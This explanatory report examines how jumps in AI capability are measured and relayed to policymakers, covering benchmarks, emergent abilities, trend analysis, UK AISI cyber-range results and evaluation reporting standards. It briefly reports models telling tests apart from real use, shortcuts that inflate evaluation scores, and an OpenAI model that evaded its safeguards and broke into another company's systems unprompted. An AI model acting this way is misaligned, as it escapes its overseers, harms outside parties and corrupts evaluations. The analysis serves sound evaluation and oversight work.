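# Communicating sudden jumps in AI capability to non-technical decision makers

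## What counts as a jump in AI capability?

A jump in AI capability is a sudden rise in what AI systems can do, or in what people outside the companies that build them know they can do. The ministers, legislators, regulators and company boards who must respond to a jump rarely run the tests themselves. They work mostly from specialists' summaries, where the word "jump" can refer to different events. A new model may be a bigger improvement than earlier progress suggested. Slow improvement may have enabled a model to finish a job it used to fail. Or a company may have published, all at once, progress it made months earlier.

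These decision makers hold different powers. Ministers can direct agencies, move money, commission tests and warn the public. Legislators write the definitions that determine which companies a law covers. For example, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act attach safety duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, needed less computation than that, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures the company published in December. Capability can therefore rise sharply without changing a company's legal duties. Regulators apply these rules and can demand documents or open investigations, but they usually cannot change the threshold themselves.

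Boards and executives of AI developers decide whether to train a model, release it or hold it back. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, and use test results to guide decisions about development and release. Boards of banks, hospitals and utilities make smaller decisions, such as how quickly to repair old software and which AI products to buy.

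### The tests behind the summaries

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do under stated conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators score and compare different models. In an explainer for policymakers, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University compares benchmarking to giving students an exam with fixed questions and grading criteria set beforehand. Fixed questions make it possible to compare this year's model with last year's. A benchmark becomes saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that this tends to happen within one to three years. On a saturated benchmark, a model may score 98% whether it has improved enormously or barely at all.

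Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing power. Better tools can raise the score of an unchanged model. Unequal effort can also distort comparisons between companies. 机器之心 noted that when Anthropic compared its models with OpenAI's in December 2026, it tested its own in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

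Even a carefully run test measures only a proxy for the risk that worries a minister. Evaluators don't carry out a biological attack to measure the risk of one, so they test something related, such as whether a model gives correct laboratory information. CSET warns that success on a task need not mean a more general ability, and that scores are inflated when a model has already been exposed to the questions. Tests can also understate capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

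### Above-trend, threshold and disclosure jumps

An above-trend jump occurs when a new model scores well above the level expected from the earlier rate of progress. If a ministry has assumed that a capability is three years away, its plan may then need an earlier deadline. But a single high score can also come from unusual methods of drawing out the model's abilities, or from a test that happens to suit the model. Results from the next few models will show whether the pace has changed.

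A threshold jump is a sudden change in practical success caused by gradual improvement in an underlying skill. Forecasts of that skill may have been correct, so a threshold jump alone is not a reason to expect faster progress. Decision makers need to know which task a model can now complete, who could exploit that, and which similar tasks it can almost do.

In a disclosure jump, a developer announces earlier progress all at once, so what outsiders know changes suddenly. Part of the message then concerns the period before the announcement, when the capability may have existed for months and any exposure to it began. Officials also have reason to ask what else remains unpublished. Treating the announcement date as the date of the advance would make progress look more abrupt than it was.

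One announcement can combine all of these. In November, a company might reveal a model that it finished in August, that beat the trend and that was the first to complete some long task. If a minister were told only the size of the rise, they would have to guess whether to revise a timetable, protect a particular system or demand better access to information.

### A worked example of a threshold

Suppose a task has 32 steps, each step succeeds or fails independently, and one failed step ruins the attempt. If *p* is the chance of success on each step, the chance of finishing the task is *p* multiplied by itself 32 times, or *p*³². The table shows this chance for three levels of skill, with a shorter task for comparison.

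| Success per step | Chance of finishing 8 steps | Chance of finishing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43% | 3% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |
| 98% | 85% | 52% |

When an AI system's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of finishing a 32-step task grows about fifteenfold, although the rise looks modest on a chart of single steps. Failures fall from ten in every hundred steps to two, and a failure at any of the 32 steps is enough to fail the whole task.

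Independence is a simplification, and real completion rates can be higher or lower than it predicts. A model that notices a failed step and tries again does much better than the table suggests. With one independent retry, 90% per step becomes 99%, and the chance of finishing 32 steps rises from 3% to 72%. Failures may also cluster in the same attempts, because a run that starts from a correct picture of the problem tends to go on well, and this raises the completion rate above the simple product. But the average success rate per step can also make a model look more reliable than it is. If a model always succeeds at 31 of the steps but succeeds at the remaining one only 10% of the time, its average is 97%, which would suggest a completion rate of about 40% instead of the true 10%.

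A pass mark can have the same effect even when a task doesn't involve a sequence of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a model has an underlying score that varies continuously, the test has a threshold, and the published result is the probability that the score exceeds the threshold. As models grow, the score can climb smoothly while the published result rises sharply near the threshold.

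### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers argued about this mechanism in the early 2020s, while studying what happened as language models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation and then improved sharply. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later passed the test with a broadly similar design and about eight times the computation.

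Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might partly explain abrupt rises in performance, because a rule that requires an exactly correct answer gives no credit for getting closer. They checked six tasks with a continuous measure of error and found that small models improved on it while their headline scores stayed near chance. They still considered this explanation incomplete, partly because abrupt rises also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose among options.

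In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule was the most likely cause of apparent jumps. Their model has the same form as the 32-step example. If a language model gets each token (a word or fragment of a word) right with probability *p*, it gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right with a probability of roughly *p*ᴸ. This assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which they conceded is untrue, but the resulting curves resembled the published ones. When they scored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, they found smooth improvement instead of a jump. When they used more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be right occasionally, but too rarely for a short test to detect. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92%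 of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave full marks or none on multiple-choice questions.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) went further than the paper in its public summary, telling readers that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". But Schaeffer and colleagues had written in their limitations section that nothing in their work should be taken to mean that language models cannot display emergent abilities.

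Later experiments supported that caution, suggesting that the scoring rule explains many apparent jumps but probably not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point on two multiple-choice benchmarks that persisted under continuous scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that learned addition from different random starting points, and finds that their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci argue that the shape of a benchmark curve cannot settle the matter, and that researchers should look for a new mechanism inside the network. For most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list, nobody has yet looked.

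For a decision maker, it is more useful to ask whether partial success counts for anything outside the test. Often it doesn't, and then a jump that comes from all-or-nothing scoring is a real change in consequences. An intruder who completes 31 of the 32 steps towards a company's payroll records still doesn't have the records, and a single error can stop a program from running. The same score can mislead when partial results are valuable. If a skilled criminal can take over from the model at step 20, the danger began well before the completion rate moved, and the late jump exaggerates the change. Partial-credit scores give earlier warning in both cases, because anyone who had watched the per-step success rate rise from 90% to 95% could have worked out the completion rate that 98% would produce.

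### Measuring a jump against a trend

To judge whether a new model's score is above trend, analysts usually plot the scores of earlier leading models against their release dates, fit a line, extend it to the new model's release date and measure the gap. The gap means little until they compare it with how far earlier models' scores were from the line. Epoch AI made this type of claim when it estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend. Analysts also fit trends to METR's time horizon, which expresses capability as a length of task.

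Single benchmarks are poor measures of jumps because they saturate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI study funded by Google DeepMind, describes a way to combine many benchmarks into one scale and finds that the scale can be used to detect rapid accelerations. The resulting Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit, so its points are mainly useful for measuring the pace of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models have advanced 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the faster pace, a model 7 points above the trend is about six months ahead of it.

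Whether a model counts as a jump depends as much on the shape of the trend line it is compared with as on the line's slope. A model far above a straight line may be exactly on a curve that bends upwards. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore fitted several candidate curves to past data and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four capability measures.

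A jump in capability can show up on one measure and not on another. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published the company's record of pretraining loss on 4 December 2026, shortly after OpenAI published its own. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model predicts text, and lower is better. It is fixed before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not capture gains from reinforcement learning.

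Models with similar loss can differ in capability. By 机器之心's account of the charts, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, about 0.279, while their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. The two measures can even rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but was less capable, scoring 137 points against 149. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's point that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared across companies.

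Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on which earlier models it is compared with, as a rough calculation from the same charts shows. Anthropic's released models scored 169.9 in June 2026 and 177.4 in September, a rise of 2.5 points a month that would reach 182.4 by November. The company's best internal model scored 186.3 that month, nearly 4 points above that trend. But Anthropic also had unreleased models that scored 175.8 in August and 181.8 in September, and a line through those scores reaches 193.8 by November, which puts the same model more than 7 points below trend. Two models are far too few for a serious fit, though the reversal shows that "above trend" is meaningless unless the writer names the models that make up the trend.

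Those unreleased models are also an example of disclosure. In December the public learned that Anthropic had a model 6.9 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. About a third of that lead already existed inside the company in September. OpenAI's figures also came out late. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since February 2026, but outsiders could see this only in November. 机器之心 adds that, according to METR's analysis, the capability index had not sped up as much, so the sevenfold figure does not mean that models were improving seven times as fast in use.

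Even specialists find it difficult to tell from outside an AI company when a capability emerged. Anthropic acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI companies. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

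### Under-reaction and over-reaction

A response is an under-reaction if it is smaller than the evidence available at the time warranted, and an over-reaction if it is larger, regardless of what happened afterwards. Bengio and colleagues describe the underlying difficulty as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

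The eventual outcome is a poor guide to whether a new capability counted as a jump. Suppose a bank's advisers reasonably estimate a one in ten chance that attackers will use a newly announced capability to do £200 million of damage. Emergency repairs would cost £5 million and prevent half of the damage, an expected saving of £10 million, so they are worth making. But there is still a nine in ten chance that no attack comes, in which case the repairs will look like panic and a board that did nothing would look shrewd.

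Good precautions make the record even harder to interpret. If the decision to make the repairs leads attackers to go elsewhere, critics can cite the resulting lack of attacks as proof that the danger was imaginary.

Disclosure jumps also make it easy to judge earlier assumptions unfairly, because they reveal information that was not public at the time. An official who assumed in October 2026 that Anthropic's best released model was the best it had was wrong, as the December figures showed. The fair test is what the official could have known in October. The September scores of unreleased models were not public, but it was well known that companies hold unreleased models, and Anthropic had just described how little outsiders could see. That evidence justified some allowance for hidden progress, though not any particular number of points. The test should also include what the official could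 have learned by asking, because otherwise a ministry could excuse any under-reaction by never asking.

How strongly to respond to the evidence also depends on how much expense and disruption the response would cause and whether it can be reversed. Two careful ministers may disagree about this even if both read the test results correctly. Weak evidence can justify asking a developer for its unpublished scores but be far too weak to justify closing a payment network.

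## How does a test result become a briefing?

Most ministers and board members never see a test result as evaluators recorded it. Several people shorten it first, each deciding which test conditions to mention. What they leave out can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is, as one result from 2026 shows.

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests the most advanced AI models. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's computer network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average.

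### From ten attempts to one score

An evaluator can summarize those ten attempts as "22 of 32 steps", "30%" or "solved". All three are accurate, but they give readers different impressions. The average of 22 combines three attempts that completed all 32 steps with seven that averaged about 18. "Solved" omits the failures, so a reader may assume that the attack works whenever someone tries it.

A 30% success rate can also understate the risk, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker with three tries would succeed at least once 66% of the time, and one with ten tries 97% of the time. These figures apply only where failures go unnoticed, because a company that spotted the first attempt would probably make the second one harder.

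Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AI safety institute at Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, is 74% to 89%. Another model that scores 87% may therefore be no better. For three successes in ten attempts, a standard formula that reproduces those figures gives a range of about 11% to 60%.

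The width of that range matters when comparing scores. UK AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Someone who has only the two percentages will report that the success rate doubled, but luck could explain a difference of that size. A second simulation, an industrial control system called Cooling Tower, provides firmer evidence of improvement. No model had completed it before, and the newer checkpoint did so in three of ten attempts.

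Both checkpoints have the same product name, so a briefing that quotes a score for "Mythos Preview" without a version may describe a weaker model than the latest one. An official who waits for a new name before asking for new results will miss the change.

### From the score to a report

Readers can expect to find the test conditions in the evaluator's report or in the system card, the document in which a developer reports a new model's test results and safeguards. One condition is the computing budget. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that testers on The Last Ones allowed 100 million tokens and that performance was still improving at that limit. Three in ten is therefore the result for that budget, and a larger budget would probably raise it. Readers who don't know this will underestimate a well-funded attacker and may overestimate a poorly funded one.

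Another condition is the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent. A poor harness, or poor elicitation generally, makes a model look weaker than it will be in skilled hands. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compares scores for the same model from different testers. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for its Claude 3.6 Sonnet, while METR had measured 0.51. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%.

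Reports may also leave out what the tests didn't cover. UK AISI's simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A reader who isn't told this may picture the model breaking into a bank's network while a security team defends it. The simulation can't show whether Mythos Preview could do that, and the question remains open.

Public reports of test results usually omit some of the test conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half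 the cases. A score from a single source therefore deserves less confidence than its precision implies.

### From the report to a headline

Few decision makers read these documents closely. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten experts on AI evaluation for *Audit Cards*, and some said that policymakers have little time or technical background and often read the reports only at a high level. Many decision makers learn of a result only from the executive summary or a press story.

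The Decoder's headline *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* is true in the sense that the newer checkpoint completed each of UK AISI's simulations at least once. But there were only two simulations, and the article gives a success rate of three in ten on one of them, Cooling Tower. Someone who hears the headline repeated in a meeting could easily conclude that the model succeeds every time. Publishers and companies also have incentives to favour the dramatic version.

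Headlines can be too reassuring as well. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinical study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small and dated model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The study's abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A health regulator who reads the story will underestimate AI because of a study that tested no leading model.

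The two researchers audited 18,574 papers and estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The median paper's model scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time of testing, a gap of about nine months at the recent pace of progress. They had to estimate the test date for many papers, and the gap was only 3.5 points among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an index score. They did not rerun the tests, so nobody knows how many of the conclusions would be wrong for a stronger model.

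### Who briefs decision makers in late 2026

Public reports let anyone compare a summary with its source. UK AISI publishes results for individual models, while the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers, combines evidence from many tests. The broader report is less likely to mislead readers with one odd score, but it is published too slowly to track a model whose results change between checkpoints.

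Company heads also brief governments in private. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reported that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to give the US government a preview of its latest models. The next month its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to brief the Trump administration and members of Congress on the models that would follow. *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that officials were still writing their framework for safety reviews and that OpenAI planned to use part of the meetings to explain how the new models would affect work.

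OpenAI had something to gain from these meetings. *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman would push for speedy approval of the company's most powerful model. But the planned agenda also included unwelcome facts. The model had repeatedly got around its safeguards and had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without instructions to do so. Altman did discuss the security breach with lawmakers, according to *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (The American Bazaar, 2026).

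Private briefings can make a disclosure jump less sudden by warning officials before a public announcement. But the person choosing the evidence may also be asking the officials for a decision, and nobody outside the room can check which test conditions were discussed. This gives governments a reason to have their own testers, though it doesn't suggest that Altman misled anyone.

In the United States, the job of turning test results into briefings belongs to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report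 to the president's science policy director, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross.

Concern about the centre's independence grew in November when ABC News published *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former government officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent director and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding.

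CAISSI had also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why. This affects briefings more directly, because legislators can't check what officials tell them against unpublished reports. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

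### What reporting standards ask for

Government evaluators agree on much of what a good report contains. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarizes a 2025 meeting in San Diego of an international network of AI institutes, with members from nine countries and the European Union. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used, because a verdict such as "improved on cyber tests" can hide a gain on one test and a failure on another. Non-specialists should be able to follow the headline findings, and any claim about real-world effects should come with its justification and uncertainties. The members did not settle how flexible report templates should be, or how much evaluators should reveal about dangerous capabilities.

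In 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science followed this with *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose and run automated tests but not how to interpret the results, so it helps least with turning a score into advice. It also leaves AI agent tests, such as The Last Ones, largely to other guides.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and any conflict of interest. It also distinguishes what evaluators should tell each of three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Details that would help an attacker should stay out of the public version, but a ministry can still ask for them.

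Staufer and colleagues propose an "audit card" that would record who the auditors are, what they evaluate and how, what access and resources they have, who chose and paid them, and who reviews their work. They scored how fully 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 covered each item, on a scale of 0 to 2. The average was 1.25 for the scope of the evaluation but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest. No report stated when its findings would become obsolete, which is important because a new checkpoint can double a score. Official guidance rarely calls for the missing information. Of 21 governance frameworks, only the EU's rules and an earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report called for disclosure of the auditors' access and resources.

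The most detailed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its authors consulted 23 experts and drew up 28 criteria. The criteria cover the model version, how testers elicited its capabilities, the number of runs, a comparison with human experts, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion, among other details. If publishing a detail would be dangerous, the developer can show it to an independent body, which publicly vouches for it. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can still score well if it is reported thoroughly.

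### How well published reports comply

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, then applied it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) to reports that companies had published in spring 2025, before the standard existed. They scored each benchmark separately. The best-documented benchmark in OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Seven criteria were not met by any report, including providing an example question and a full account of elicitation.

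Missing details about a test can hide an improvement in capability. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used an easy format in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, asked the models to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have missed this improvement. OpenAI had not ignored SecureBio's recommended format, which SecureBio published only after the report came out.

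Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The virology comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, a health minister who was told the model is "about as good as an expert" would ask very different questions from one who was told it is "better than the last Gemini".

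The scores involve judgement, and Reed and colleagues invited the companies to object before finalising them. They chose reports that were already unusually detailed, so the industry as a whole probably did worse in 2025. Reporting seemed to them to be improving, and companies' 2026 reports may well score higher.

### Do the results show that a model is safe?

Even a complete report can fail to explain why its results mean that a model is safe to release. This is the main complaint in Stein-Perlman's review of the same generation of reports. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth, which was close to saturation. OpenAI judged that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its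 mind.

Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many of its tests, but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests had led to its conclusions. Sonnet 4 could be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without saying whether it would still consider the model safe if the model outperformed experts.

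Stein-Perlman's argument is about the reasoning in the reports, and a badly argued conclusion can still be correct. For example, Meta's model turned out not to have dangerous cyber capabilities, even though the low scores Meta relied on were wrong.

No company replied in the comments under the article. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that existing tests reveal little about real usefulness because they don't require long-term memory or continuous learning. That would make test scores a weaker reason for either alarm or reassurance.

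Reed and colleagues are more sympathetic to the companies. They note that OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and that developers may have good reasons to weigh all the evidence together instead of committing to a fixed rule. But they think developers could still publish, in advance, a set of results that would make them raise their estimate of the risk. This seems a fair compromise because it would let outsiders see whether a developer had changed its standard after seeing the results.

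Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that readers need to know what the evaluators did, what the result implies and what anyone should do differently because of it. This information would also help officials act on the results. Manheim warns against ignoring imperfect tests too, since the usual alternative is to make policy with no evidence.

### Checking a broad claim against a narrow test

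*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford HAI guide for policymakers, suggests three questions that officials can use without technical training: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim? The first question separates things a test can measure directly, such as accuracy in arithmetic, from abstract qualities such as intelligence. Claims about abstract qualities need much more evidence.

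They give the example of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. If an AI system solves a set of olympiad problems, that supports the claim that it can solve problems of that kind. It does not establish that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, which also takes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking. The contest was not designed to measure these abilities.

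A claim that goes beyond its evidence may still turn out to be true. In May 2026 OpenAI published its model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open for 80 years, and outside mathematicians verified it. The disproof is much stronger evidence of expert ability than any contest score, because no expert had found one.

Salaudeen and colleagues judge whether a test supports a claim by asking whether the test covers the relevant cases, agrees with established measures, captures the quality in question and holds up in other settings. They also ask what happens when people act on the result. Their main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with doctorates score about 65%. They find that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics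 and chemistry. It gives weaker support to claims about specialised science in general, since the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering. It gives very little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning.

The guide is mostly about companies that overstate what their models can do, but its questions also apply to reassuring claims. For example, "Our model scored 5%, so it can't help hackers" draws a broad conclusion from a narrow test. The claim is also unreliable if the testers put little effort into getting the model to succeed.

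## What does a capture-the-flag score show, and how is it misread?

A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a security exercise built around a deliberately vulnerable computer system. The player has to find a weakness in the system and use it to reach a short piece of hidden text, called the flag. People do these tasks for training and in contests. Evaluators like them for testing AI models because a model either returns the right text or doesn't, which makes scoring simple. Sometimes a model reaches the flag by a shortcut the task's designers didn't intend, which would overstate its skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a score, as it explains in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

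AISI sorts its CTF tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. "Technical non-expert" tasks suit someone like a data analyst, who knows computers but little about security. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the 70 tasks it uses for comparisons over time include 18 technical non-expert, 25 apprentice, 19 practitioner and 8 expert tasks. The levels measure difficulty for people, not how much damage an attack would do, and some tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI models.

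A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines in which a model must carry out an attack from beginning to end. A CTF task tests one skill at a time, while a range also tests whether the model can choose its next move, connect dozens of steps and keep track of what it has learned. AISI's two ranges in spring 2026 were The Last Ones, which has about 20 machines, and Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation.

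### The April 2026 results

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. On a multi-step test called The Last Ones, it averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview did not complete another test, Cooling Tower.

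In the test, Mythos Preview started inside an undefended network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access.

### 73% is not the chance that an attack succeeds

AISI's figure of 73% on expert-level hacking is the model's average success rate over tasks that each contain a deliberately planted weakness. An executive may take it to mean that an attack on the company would succeed about three times in four. But a real attacker doesn't know whether a usable weakness exists, needs a way into the network, and has to link many steps without being noticed. The same model succeeded 30% of the time on The Last Ones, which requires linking many steps but has no defenders. The misreading therefore exaggerates the danger to a well-run organisation, though nobody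 knows by how much, because no formula converts a CTF score into a rate of successful attacks.

The average also doesn't show which tasks the model can do. A model could score about 73% by solving nearly three quarters of the tasks every time and the rest never, or by solving every task about three times in four. The first model can't yet exploit some of the kinds of weakness tested, but an attacker using the second could exploit every kind by trying repeatedly.

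For a government, the misreading can also hide a danger, because attackers can choose many targets. Suppose an automated attack works against one company in a hundred. Each company can reasonably call its own risk small, but a criminal group that tries 5,000 companies will get into about 50 of them, and a minister has to plan for those break-ins.

### One attempt or twelve

Evaluators count attempts differently. AISI reports the average success rate of single attempts, known as pass@1. Others report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a 20% chance of solving each task on each independent attempt, its chance of failing a task 12 times in a row is 0.8¹², or about 7%. Its score therefore rises from 20% under pass@1 to about 93% under pass@12, with no change in the model's ability.

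Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scoring rules of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. The table shows the results that four of those rules would give for the same two levels of skill.

| Test | Scoring rule | 5% chance per attempt | 20% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's CTF tasks | pass@1 | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic's tests on Ethereum contracts | pass@8 | 34% | 83% |
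| OpenAI's CTF tasks | pass@12 | 46% | 93% |
| OpenAI's cyber ranges | pass@16 | 56% | 97% |

Someone who compares an OpenAI score with an AISI score without checking the rules will overrate the model that had more attempts. To convert one score into the other, you need the results for each task, because you can't tell from the headline figures how much the extra attempts helped. For example, if a model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@1 (one attempt per task) and its pass@12 (twelve attempts per task) are both 20%.

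The right scoring rule depends on whether the attacker can keep trying unnoticed. Pass@12, which counts a task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, is closer to the real risk from a thief with a stolen laptop, but it greatly overstates the danger from an intruder on a closely watched network.

### Small gains near the maximum

A rise from 90% to 95% looks minor on a chart that runs from 0 to 100, but it halves the failures, from ten in a hundred attempts to five. If an attack takes many steps, as in the 32-step example above, halving the failures can raise the completion rate several-fold.

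UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's apprentice tasks, about the same as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. A minister who saw only that score would have wrongly concluded that the new model changed nothing. These easier tasks left little room for a difference to show, but one appeared on a harder test, The Last Ones.

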